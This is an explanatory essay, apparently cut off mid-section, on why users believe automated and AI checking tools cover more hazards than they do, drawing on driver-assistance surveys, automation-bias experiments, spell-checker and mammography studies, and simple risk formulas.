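# Why users assume an AI tool checks more than it does

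## What partial coverage is and why it matters

Automated checking tools, from the sensors in a car to AI programs that read medical scans, usually check for a limited set of problems, but their users often believe they check for more. For example, a blind-spot monitor, a conventional system that needs no AI, uses sensors at the rear of the car to watch the strip of road alongside and turns on a light near the door mirror when another vehicle enters that strip. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies*, these monitors cannot accurately detect bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed. If the light is off, there is probably no ordinary car in the next lane, but there could still be a cyclist.

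Most owners seem not to know this. University of Iowa researchers surveyed drivers who had recently bought a car of model year 2016 or 2017 with driver-assistance features, working for the research foundation of AAA, the American motoring organisation (AAA, 2018). On blind-spot monitoring, 80% of drivers either did not know the limitations or wrongly believed that the system could monitor the road behind the car or reliably detect bicycles, pedestrians and fast-passing vehicles. The survey measured beliefs about what the system covers and did not test whether the monitors missed anything. The 80% includes both drivers who did not know the limits and drivers who held a false belief, so the second group may be much smaller. The cars are also now about ten years old.

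*Coverage* means the set of events or errors that a tool can detect under the conditions in which it is being used. *Over-inference of coverage* is a user's belief that this set is wider than it is. This phrase is descriptive, since the field has no established term for the belief. A *miss within scope* is a failure to report an event that the tool was built to detect, such as when the monitor stays dark beside an ordinary car at ordinary speed. An *out-of-scope event* is one that the tool was never built to detect or cannot currently detect, such as a pedestrian beside the car. The border is not always sharp, because a monitor may detect some bicycles some of the time.

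The two failures look the same to the driver. In both cases, no light comes on and the driver does not act. This is an *omission error*, a failure to act on a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. The causes differ, however, so better sensors reduce misses within scope but do not change how often out-of-scope events occur. Much of the experimental work on missing alerts concerns misses within scope, and applying its results to out-of-scope events requires some argument.

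### By kind, by object, by condition

Some tools cover only certain kinds of problem. Accessibility checkers, for example, scan web pages for faults that shut out people with disabilities, but they can miss most of them. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* (2018) tested 13 checkers on a page with 142 planted faults. The best found 40% of the faults and the worst 13%. They miss some faults because finding them takes human judgment. A program can detect that a picture has a text description, but a person has to judge whether the description is accurate. When the testers also counted faults that a tool only flagged for a person to check, the best score rose to 50%, but the tool that reached it had fully detected only 28% by itself. The UK's Department for Education uses "coverage" in much the same sense. It puts the coverage of such programs at roughly 30 to 40% and warns its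 web teams that the programs often miss serious faults.

AI tools can be narrow in the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that examines head CT scans for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A low probability is evidence about bleeding, but not about whether the same scan shows a tumour.

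Coverage can also be partial by place or object, when a tool checks for the right kind of event but only in certain areas or among certain things. The blind-spot monitor is an example because the danger is a collision whether the object alongside is a car or a bicycle. After the March 2026 runway collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport, a similar question arose about which places or objects the airport's alert system covered.

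Finally, a tool may cover an event only under some conditions. Automatic emergency braking depends on cameras or sensors that ice, snow or dirt can block, and *AAA*, a Safety+Health magazine report on the AAA survey, adds that a third of drivers whose cars had the feature did not realise this. People can also turn off part of a tool's coverage. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, retells a press account of a warship off Bahrain in 1987 whose crew had a system for tracking radar signals. Somebody had turned off the audible alarm because the beeping bothered him. The system still detected an approaching Iraqi jet and flashed a sign, but anyone relying on the sound got no warning. The operator was looking away, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Coverage that depends on conditions is probably the hardest to keep in mind, because a correct belief about what a tool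 covers can become wrong when conditions change.

### How over-inference differs from automation bias and complacency

Two older concepts are closely related. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that it usually takes the form of omission errors or commission errors. In a commission error, a person follows incorrect directions from the automation. *Automation complacency* is a failure of attention in which people monitor an automated process poorly because they assume it is working. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency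 and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Over-inference is a belief about which questions the tool's output answers, and a user can hold it while judging the tool's accuracy correctly. Suppose a driver correctly believes that her monitor catches 95 of every 100 cars that enter the blind spot, but wrongly assumes that it also detects cyclists, and pulls across one. Another driver may know the monitor's limits and still stop glancing over his shoulder on a dull commute, which is complacency without over-inference. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, describes the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. An automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This looks more like complacency, because the system failed at a task it was meant to perform.

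Lee and See also offer the closest thing to an established vocabulary for errors about range. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do, and they treat *specificity* as a separate property. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular sub-functions and modes rather than the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation. A driver who trusts the monitor equally for cars and bicycles lacks functional specificity, and one who trusts the emergency brake equally in sun and snow lacks temporal specificity. These terms do not fit uncovered events perfectly, because Lee and See have in mind components that the automation has, and no component exists for an uncovered event.

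Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. These are performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers developed it). The distinction helps to explain why users who judge a tool's accuracy correctly can still easily misjudge how much it checks. A good track record is information about performance, but the range of what a tool checks depends mostly on its process and purpose, which a user who has only the track record has to infer.

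Kahn and colleagues conclude that wide gaps between what users think a technology can do and what it can do may lead to automation bias or make it worse, so over-inference is one of several routes to an omission error. Over-inference also makes human oversight of AI harder. Gaube and colleagues list *handover*, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the boundary of its competence, as one way oversight can reduce harm. This only works if somebody notices the boundary, and the display can be just as blank during an out-of-scope event as in a safe situation.

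### The risk that remains when there is no alert

Four quantities determine how much danger is left when a tool gives no alert. Let p be the share of cases that contain a hazard, c the share of those hazards that the tool covers, d the detection rate within coverage, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. The tool catches a fraction cd of all hazards, so a fraction 1 − cd passes without an alert. Of the harmless cases, a fraction 1 − f also passes without one. Dividing the silent hazards by all the silent cases gives

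P(hazard | no alert) = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

on the assumption that out-of-scope hazards never trigger an alert.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 cases with p = 2%, d = 95% and f = 0, 200 cases contain a hazard and 9,800 do not. A user who assumes full coverage (c = 1) expects the tool to catch 190 hazards and miss 10, which would leave a risk of about 0.1% in the 9,810 cases without an alert. If c is really 0.4, the tool covers only 80 of the hazards and catches 76 of them. The other 124 are among 9,924 cases without an alert, so the risk is about 1.25%, roughly twelve times what the user expects. The absence of an alert still lowers the risk from 2%, but by much less than the user assumes.

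Of those 124 hazards, 4 are misses within scope and 120 are out-of-scope events. Even if the tool caught every hazard within its scope (d = 100%), the risk would fall only from 1.25% to 1.21%. As the tool becomes more accurate, a user who assumes full coverage underestimates the risk by a larger factor. At d = 99%, that user expects a risk of about 0.02%, but the true risk is about 1.22%, roughly sixty times as high.

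Ordinary test statistics can mislead in the same way. Cazares describes a hypothetical air-cargo screener that examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It raises an alarm on 90 of the threats and on 500 harmless items. Of the 9,510 items without an alarm, 10 contain a threat, or about 1 in 950. The share of items without an alarm that are harmless, called the *negative predictive value*, is therefore 99.9%, and Cazares concludes that an operator can rest assured when no alarm sounds. As she states, this conclusion depends on the test items being representative of what the machine would screen in use.

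Suppose instead that only 40 of every 100 real threats are of a type the machine can detect. It now catches 36 and passes 64, leaving aside the few that would set off a false alarm by chance. The chance that an item passed without an alarm is a threat rises to 64 in 9,564, about 1 in 150. The negative predictive value is still 99.3%, but threats are so rare that a machine that never raised an alarm would score 99.0%. A high negative predictive value is therefore weak evidence of wide coverage.

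The formula uses only the product cd, which is what the accessibility audit measured. The best tool found 40% of the faults, but that figure does not separate the faults it could not detect from those it could have detected but missed. Keeping c and d apart matters because people learn them from different sources. A maker who tests a tool only on events within its coverage measures d. A user who reads that figure as the share of all hazards caught overestimates the tool's coverage without misjudging its accuracy. The value of c also depends on how often each hazard occurs in the user's own work. The auditors chose the mix of faults when they planted 142 of them in one page, and a real website will have a different mix.

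### When a partial tool makes the pair worse

A tool that catches some hazards and does no harm of its own improves safety if people keep looking as carefully as before, but many do not. Human-factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when a tool gives an alert, from *reliance*, not acting or checking when it gives none. Safety+Health reported an example of reliance from the AAA survey of drivers who use rear cross-traffic alert, which warns of vehicles approaching from the side as the car backs up. One in 4 of these drivers said they sometimes reverse without looking over their shoulder.

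Let h0 be the share of hazards that a person detects without the tool and h1 the share that the person detects with it. Within coverage, the tool catches a fraction d and the person catches a fraction h1 of what the tool misses. Outside coverage only the person is looking. Joint detection is therefore

c[d + (1 − d)h1] + (1 − c)h1

which must exceed h0 if the tool is to help. Again with illustrative numbers, let c = 0.4, d = 0.95 and h0 = 0.80. Of every 100 hazards, 40 then lie within coverage and 60 outside it.

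| | Found within coverage (of 40) | Found outside coverage (of 60) | Total found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, h0 = 0.80 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| With tool, h1 = 0.70 | 39.4 | 42 | 81.4 |
| With tool, h1 = 0.60 | 39.2 | 36 | 75.2 |

If the person's own detection falls to 70%, the pair catches 81.4% of hazards, slightly more than the person alone, but if it falls to 60%, the pair catches only 75.2%, which is worse. The break-even point is about 68%. At 60%, the tool almost eliminates misses within its coverage, but missed hazards outside it double from 12 to 24.

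A person who relaxes when using the tool is not necessarily lazy. If coverage were complete, the tool alone would catch 95% of hazards and the person alone 80%, so handing over the whole job would be a sensible way to save effort. With c = 0.4, the same decision leaves only 38% of hazards detected. A user who knows the true coverage could instead leave the covered hazards to the tool and concentrate on the rest. If she detects 90% of those, then out of 100 hazards the tool finds 38 and she finds 54, for a total of 92. The tool performs identically in the 38% and 92% cases, and the difference comes from what the user believes it covers.

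The formula's simplifications mostly make the tool look better than it is. The formula assumes that a person catches hazards the tool missed at the ordinary rate h1, although an object that is hard for a sensor to see may be hard for a person too, and it leaves out the time spent on false alarms. It also treats h1 as the individual's choice, when an organisation often makes that choice for everyone. In Cazares's cargo example, staff open only the items that set off an alarm and load the others unexamined, so the procedure sets h1 to zero. The screener finds 90 of 100 threats with complete coverage and 36 with 40% coverage. Cazares's improved design adds a second, more expensive machine that examines only the 590 items the first one flags, so a threat outside the first machine's coverage would normally never reach the second, even if the second could detect it.

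## How the absence of an alert comes to be read as safety

A driver who has just bought a car with a blind-spot monitor has good reason to keep looking over her shoulder, because she does not yet know how well the monitor works. Over the next few weeks, she sees a car whenever the light is on and an empty lane whenever it is off. Each glance takes her eyes off the road ahead and tells her nothing new, so she glances less, and then hardly at all. She has no evidence that the monitor fails to detect bicycles, because no cyclist was in the blind spot while she was still checking.

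After that, she has little chance of discovering her mistake. If she doesn't look and a cyclist beside her brakes in time, she will probably never know the cyclist was there. The monitor keeps alerting her correctly to cars, so she may trust it more and more without learning anything new about what it covers.

### How much a clean record shows

Her reasoning has some basis, since each check that finds nothing is some evidence that the tool covers everything. How much evidence depends on how common the hazard is. Take again the illustrative tool, which detects 95% of the hazards it covers and never gives a false alarm. Suppose hazards occur in 2% of cases and the user finds 80% of them when she looks for herself. She checks 100 cases in which the tool gave no alert and finds nothing. The probability of that result is about 92% if the tool covers every hazard and about 37% if it covers only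 40% of them. A user who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of full coverage at about 72%.

If hazards are a hundred times rarer, the same 100 clean checks are almost no evidence of how much the tool covers. They are at least 99% likely whether it covers everything or only 40%, so a user who began undecided should remain undecided. But 100 clean checks look the same to the user at either hazard rate, and people are unlikely to adjust for the difference without help.

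Some failures are too rare for any individual to learn about by waiting. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites earlier work on systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use (more than 1,100 years of continuous running), whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Rare events are also harder to notice when they happen. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among the weaknesses of air traffic controllers, and describes this weakness as typical of skilled operators generally.

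Specialists who try to list possible failures in advance have a related difficulty. According to the same report, it is doubtful that any reliability analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's radar approach facility with a digger. That was an equipment failure, not a gap in an alert's coverage, but a designer deciding what an alert should detect has to work from a similar list.

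### Compliance and reliance

Researchers can observe whether a person checks, but not directly why. This is one reason they use two terms that describe behaviour, compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (not acting when there is no alert). In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler ran an experiment to find out how independent the two behaviours are.

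*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes reliance as a tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the state of the world. This definition is close to the belief that no alert means no danger. But the article also says that reliance and compliance are observable behaviours that imply no particular psychological cause. A driver who does not look over her shoulder may think the lane is clear, or she may be busy with a junction ahead.

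Compliance and reliance respond to different kinds of error. A user who acts on a false alarm usually discovers the mistake when she looks and finds nothing. After enough false alarms, she responds more slowly to alerts or ignores some of them, which is a loss of compliance. A miss is a reason to doubt the periods without alerts, so a user who knows about it should start checking during those periods, which is a loss of reliance. A miss has no bearing on whether the next alert will be correct. Compliance should depend on how often an alert means a real hazard, and reliance on how often no alert means no hazard.

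People follow this scheme only roughly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In the resulting experiments, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. A plausible explanation is that a tool that keeps raising false alarms seems poor overall, so its users go back to watching the raw information. Other experiments have found that both kinds of error reduce both compliance and reliance, though false alarms still have the larger effect on compliance and misses on reliance.

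Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, checked for the same pattern in where people look. Participants flew a simulated drone while carrying out a ground surveillance task. One group had no automated monitor for the health of the aircraft's systems, another had a perfect one, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. They report results consistent with the distinction between reliance and compliance.

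Misses can reduce a user's reliance on a tool only if she finds out about them. She discovers false alarms by complying with them, but when she relies on the tool, she isn't looking for the problems it misses. Her reliance therefore keeps her from seeing much of the evidence that would reduce it.

Designers add to this effect for good reasons. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that safety-related alarms usually have very low thresholds because their designers want to miss as few critical events as possible. This produces many false alarms, and users who experience many of them may respond late or not at all, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. The low threshold also means that an event within the alarm's coverage rarely passes without an alert. Users who rely on the absence of an alert are then right about covered events, and their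 experience gives them little reason to treat events outside the coverage differently.

### The same events with and without an aid

A person who misses an event while using a monitoring aid might have missed it without the aid too. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether the aid makes a difference. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which gives the title of their report as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, describes 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid.

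*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment's design. Each student completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. The main task was to keep a marker aligned with a moving circle using a joystick. At the same time, the students watched a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint, one gauge entered its red zone, or three gauges did so together. Half the students had a conventional monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response, but failed to announce six of the 100, two of each kind. The other students had no aid, so both groups had the same information on those six events.

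Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events (3%), and students with it missed 2.44 (41%). The report's discussion gives the aided group a success rate of 65%, but the mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%. The experimenters counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, so the figures measure failures to respond at all.

The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid might fail to detect some events, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Knowing this did not prevent the omissions. The students also made errors of compliance, following the aid in an average of 3.92 of six other events where the instruments contradicted its recommendation.

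The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate afterwards was about 81%. Students who agreed that the aid allowed them to off-load responsibility made more omission errors, with a correlation of 0.44. Skitka also correlated errors with each student's estimate of the aid's reliability, but the report's table and text give opposite results, so it is better to leave that finding aside.

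Every event the aid missed was of a type it announced at other times, so the experiment tested misses within the aid's scope. It also measured users' beliefs about the aid's accuracy and found that they could underestimate its accuracy and still rely on it too much. An omission error is therefore not proof that the user believed the tool had wide coverage.

### Constant and changing reliability

If users stop checking because a tool behaves the same way every time, a tool whose performance varies should keep them alert. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments with 40 people in all. Participants worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, doing the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The automation detected a constant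 share of the malfunctions for some participants and a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the display in an earlier report on the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Four meters fluctuated around their centres, and a malfunction showed as a shift away from the centre. Normally the automation detected the shift, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a malfunction, a green light labelled "OK" stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shift and press a key. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, the automation detected 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability, and the participant had to catch the rest.

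The 24 participants in this version knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The experimenters had also told them to focus on the other two tasks. In the first ten-minute block, the constant-reliability and changing-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the share of malfunctions they caught after the automation missed them. In all 11 later blocks, the changing-reliability group did better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

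Participants whose automation always missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes were no better at catching them than participants whose automation always missed two. This result does not fit the account of a user whose checks keep finding nothing, because the first group had plenty to find. They may not have known how much they were missing, since a malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds. Skitka's gauges also returned to normal after ten seconds, so in both experiments a participant who was looking elsewhere could miss an event and see no consequence.

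The amount of other work mattered too. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or changing. Presumably, being busy gave people no reason to think that the automation detected a wider range of faults. The difference is easier to explain by where they were looking, although the gap between constant and changing reliability among people with other tasks suggests that expectations also affected how often they looked.

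These were again misses within scope, because the undetected malfunctions looked the same as the detected ones. Still, the result for constant reliability is disturbing for partial coverage. A monitor that never detects bicycles is constant in that respect, so its user sees no change that might prompt them to start checking again.

### One failure in simulated air traffic control

In the older experiments the automation failed repeatedly, but in real work an operator may meet just one failure after a long period without any. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues came closer to real work in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), where the automation failed only once. Their 192 participants managed simulated air traffic and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. One form of automation highlighted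 conflicts and near-misses for the participant to resolve, while a more powerful form resolved conflicts itself.

Human-factors researchers usually expect people to perform better in routine conditions with the more powerful form of automation but respond worse when it fails, because they are less involved in the task. This experiment partly found the opposite. Among participants whose only aid was the highlighting, the share who missed its failure was 42 percentage points higher than among those whose only aid was the automation that resolved conflicts. When participants had both forms and both failed, the share was 15 points higher. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention to possible conflicts.

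When participants had both aids and only the resolving automation failed, the working highlights helped them notice 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights, and 8 percentage points fewer of them missed the failure. But the same display made another kind of failure harder to see, and in practice an operator cannot easily tell which kind she is facing.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In their simulated air traffic task, people with less powerful automation resolved missed conflicts faster than people with more powerful automation. The two findings may be compatible, since one is about how quickly people respond and the other is about whether they notice. An aid that leaves decisions to its user may keep her practised at resolving conflicts while still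 controlling where she looks.

Both 2025 experiments concern conflicts that the automation was supposed to handle, so these too are misses within scope. They are simulations with planned failures and do not replicate the older results with a working AI system. There is a strong argument that the problem could be worse with AI, but an argument is weaker support than an experiment. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, points out that machine-learning systems do not have rules that a user can inspect, and that even their developers may not know which features of a situation the system uses. Users have to learn the system's limits from experience, and what they have learned can go out of date when the system changes.

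Endsley also doubts that people can tell when they have lost track of a situation. She cites an analysis of 37 studies which found that people's awareness of what was going on correlated very poorly with how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. These figures are self-reports and don't show whether drivers misjudged which hazards the system covered, but they suggest that users will not reliably notice when they have stopped checking.

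### From missed alerts to misjudged range

In each of these experiments, the tool failed at something it was supposed to do. A participant could have known exactly what the tool covered and still missed the event, so the experiments do not prove that people think their tools cover more than they do. Skitka's students were even pessimistic about their tool's accuracy.

The effect on attention does carry over. A student who has stopped looking at a gauge will miss its needle moving, whether or not the aid was built to detect that movement. If the hazards an aid detects appear in the same place as hazards it doesn't, a user who stops looking there for the first kind also stops looking for the second. This can happen with the blind spot beside a car, or with a medical scan that a program checks for only one disease. The experiments give fairly good grounds to expect omission errors in such cases,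 without assuming anything about what the user believes.

The inference from no alert to no hazard is weaker when the hazards a tool doesn't cover appear in a different place from those it does. A user who knows that her tool monitors the gauges but not the map can ignore the gauges and study the map, and the tool may even give her more time to do so. Whether people divide their attention this way depends on what they believe the tool covers, which these experiments did not vary.

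A small change to Skitka's design would test whether people miss events because they assume the aid covers them. The aid could announce every waypoint and every single-gauge event but never the events in which three gauges move together. The experimenter would tell one group of students exactly which events the aid covers and leave another group to work it out. If the second group missed more of the three-gauge events, and also said afterwards that they had expected the aid to announce them, the experiment would link omission errors to overestimating what the aid covers. Including some students without an aid would help, since three-gauge events might be harder or easier to see than the rest.

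### When checking less is sensible

A serious objection to calling any of this a failing is that attention is limited, and a person who double-checks everything gains nothing from the tool. If the aid is good and checking takes a lot of effort, she should check less and accept an occasional missed event so that she can do other work better. Skitka's figures lend the objection some support. Students with the aid missed far more of the six unannounced events than students without it, but over all 100 events they averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

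The argument can be put as a rule. Let q be the chance that a hazard is present when there is no alert, s the chance that a check would find it, L the cost of missing it and k the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

qsL > k

and a user who checks less often than this recommends is relying too much on the tool, while one who checks more often is wasting effort. On this view a missed event does not by itself show complacency, since even the best policy will miss some.

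Parasuraman's participants do not fit the rule very well. If they had weighed benefits and drawbacks accurately, those with seven missed malfunctions every ten minutes should have watched the meters more closely than those with two and caught a larger share, but they did not. A defender of the objection could fairly reply that they reasoned sensibly from poor information, because uncaught malfunctions vanished. But that would mean sensible reasoning is not enough when the user has the wrong value for q.

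When a tool covers only some hazards, the user is likely to have the wrong value for q, because q depends on c, the share of hazards that the tool covers. Suppose that missing a hazard is 200 times as bad as spending the time on a check, and that a check finds 80% of hazards. Checking is then worthwhile whenever q is above 0.625%. For the illustrative tool, a user who assumes full coverage puts q at about 0.1%, applies this rule correctly, and stops checking. If the tool really covers 40% of hazards, stopping is the wrong decision, because q is about 1.25% and the expected benefit of each check is twice the burden of doing it.

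The same unstated assumption can appear in the research literature. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, says that if a system is consistently reliable, relying on it will raise the team's performance to 100%. This is true only if the system is reliable over the whole task.

The rule also assumes that the person who skips a check is the one harmed by a mistake. A driver who stops looking over her shoulder saves some effort, but the cyclist bears most of the risk. She could know exactly what the monitor covers, act in her own interest and still check too little.

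A user could try to learn the tool's coverage, c, by checking cases herself for a while. If 2% of cases contain hazards and the tool covers 40% of them, she would need to examine about 300 cases without alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard. If hazards are a hundred times rarer, she would need about 30,000. Few people will do that with a tool they bought to save themselves the work, so for rare hazards they have to judge its coverage by something other than their own checks.

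## How marking some items makes the rest look checked

Users judge how much a tool checks partly by the marks it makes. A spelling checker underlines some words, and a social media platform puts warnings on some posts. An unmarked item may have passed a check, or the tool may never have checked it, and the two cases look identical on most displays.

Microsoft's *The spelling check is complete* describes how much users can depend on knowing whether a check has finished. Designers removed a message box with those words because users could only click it away. Complaints began within hours, since people who ran the spelling check by hand could no longer tell when it had finished, and the designers soon put the box back. Users could then tell when the program had stopped looking, but not which mistakes it could find, and they could easily take "complete" to mean that it had checked for every kind.

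### Inference and attention

If a colleague returned a draft with four typos circled, most writers would assume the rest had none, because a helpful colleague who had stopped reading at page three would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by listeners' assumption that speakers cooperate and say as much as the listener needs. On the conversational account, people extend this assumption to software, so they treat four underlined words as a complete list of errors, even though nobody chose those marks with their needs in mind.

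On the attention account, marks draw the eye, so people spend less time on whatever has no mark, regardless of what they believe about the tool. Some marks are designed to draw the eye. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, for example, puts prompts on suspicious regions of a mammogram to draw the reader's attention there, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, and readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot. A prompt in the right place helps with that, but if the reader then looks less carefully everywhere else, a cancer without a prompt becomes easier to miss. Many participants in Bowden's air traffic simulation may have missed the highlighting's failure for the same reason.

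The conversational and attention accounts suggest different remedies. If users infer that unmarked items passed a check, a tool could prevent this by also marking the items that did pass, so that only unchecked items are left unmarked. If marks instead draw attention away from unmarked items, adding more marks should not help and might do harm. Knowing exactly what the tool covers protects users from the mistaken inference, but they may still look in the wrong place if the attention account is right.

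There is some direct evidence that labels compete for attention. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tracked the gaze of 30 people as they looked at faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human", or unlabelled. Labelled faces drew more and shorter fixations, but people did not look at them longer overall. Participants saw one face at a time, so the experiment shows competition between a label and its own image. It did not test whether a label on one item takes attention from another.

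### Errors that a spelling checker leaves plain

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an experiment by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter. Half used Microsoft Word with its coloured underlining. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, made an average of 5 errors, and those with lower scores made 12.3. With the software, the averages were 16 and 17 respectively.

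These totals combine several kinds of error, so they do not show what happened to the text that the software didn't underline. The full experiment, with 65 undergraduate and graduate students, separated these kinds. Galletta and his colleagues used a letter with five errors that Word 2003 would underline, five correct passages that it would underline by mistake, and five errors that it would not underline, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

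When the software correctly underlined an error, it brought weaker writers up to the level of stronger ones, as its makers intended. When it underlined correct text by mistake, both groups did worse than with the software off, because they followed its advice and introduced errors. There were also errors the software did not underline. With it off, strong writers found many more of these than weak writers did. With it on, the strong writers left about twice as many uncorrected as before and did no better than the weak writers. The experimenters had expected weak writers to be harmed most.

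Skill at the task therefore did not protect these writers. Their counterparts without the software found the errors, so these writers could have found them too, and they evidently searched less well when the software was on. Both accounts can explain this. The writers may have assumed that unmarked text had passed the check, or the coloured lines may have taken up their attention. They may also have been glad to skip tedious work. The experiment counted errors and did not measure what the writers believed the software could find.

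It is also unclear how many of the five errors were misses within scope. A spelling checker that only looks up each word in a dictionary cannot flag "role", because "role" is a word, so the error is outside its scope. For a grammar checker, it could be a miss within scope. Word ran both checkers together and marked their findings with similar wavy lines, so users could not tell from the page which kinds of error each one covered. Current AI writing tools would probably catch "role-out", but a language checker cannot detect a wrong price in a letter.

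### Mammograms with and without software

Mammography is a harder test because radiologists are trained to search the whole image. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half with cancer, both with and without AI decision support. After discussing their findings, they detected 307 of the 379 cancers (81%) without the AI and 284 (75%) with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had detected without it and detected 16 they had previously missed.

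This could be the loss that both accounts predict, but another change complicates it. The number of false alarms among the 379 cancer-free mammograms also fell, from 124 to 53. Radiologists using the AI had become less willing to call anything suspicious. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, which it measures as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

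where H is the share of cancers that the readers call suspicious, F is the share of cancer-free cases that they call suspicious, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. From the published counts, d′ rises from about 1.33 without the AI to 1.75 with it. The radiologists discriminated better with the AI's help and still found fewer cancers.

A likely explanation is that the AI moved the readers' threshold. Its developers calibrated it to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. When radiologists originally read these mammograms in ordinary screening, they caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy cases. With the AI, the readers in the experiment moved partway back towards those figures. The totals also mix cancers the AI flagged with cancers it didn't, so they cannot show how many of the 39 losses followed from a missing mark.

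An experiment with older software gave the opposite result for detection. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 screening mammograms that had originally been read as negative. In 31 of these cases, the woman later developed an interval cancer, meaning one found between screening rounds. The software marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31, so a reader who trusted the unmarked areas would have missed the other 15. But the 19 radiologists in the experiment identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the 31 cases when they used the software, up from 32.2% without it.

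That seems to be evidence against missing marks doing much harm. But the radiologists also recalled more women without cancer (23.9% compared with 16.9%), and d′ hardly changed (0.49 without the software and 0.51 with it). They had mostly become more willing to recall women. The overall gain of 58 readings out of 589 could also include a loss, since the total would be the same if the marks had led to 80 more detections among the cancers they covered and 22 fewer among the others.

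Whether people could have found what the software missed also matters. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a program for chest X-rays missed 13 lesions, and at least one human reader found 12 of them. A reader who searched less because of the program could therefore miss lesions they would otherwise have found. This was unlikely to happen much in the study because readers interpreted each X-ray before they saw the program's marks, so a missing mark could not affect their initial search. However, using the program this way saves no reading time.

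In all three image-reading experiments, the program missed the kind of abnormality it was built to find. None of them directly tests what happens when a program looks for bleeding on a head scan that also contains a tumour. To test that, researchers would have to count how often radiologists miss the tumour with and without the program, and report scans with a highlighted bleed separately from scans without one. If the attention account is right, radiologists should miss the tumour more often on the highlighted scans. The conversational account predicts that they could miss it just as often on the scans without a highlight, because they may take "no bleeding" to mean "nothing wrong".

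### Warnings on false headlines

Research on online misinformation comes closest to testing how much people believe has been checked. The *implied truth effect* occurs when putting warnings on some false items makes the false items without warnings seem more credible. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named it and began with a proof that a perfectly rational reader would show it. The labels in the paper's experiments represented the work of human fact-checkers and involved no AI.

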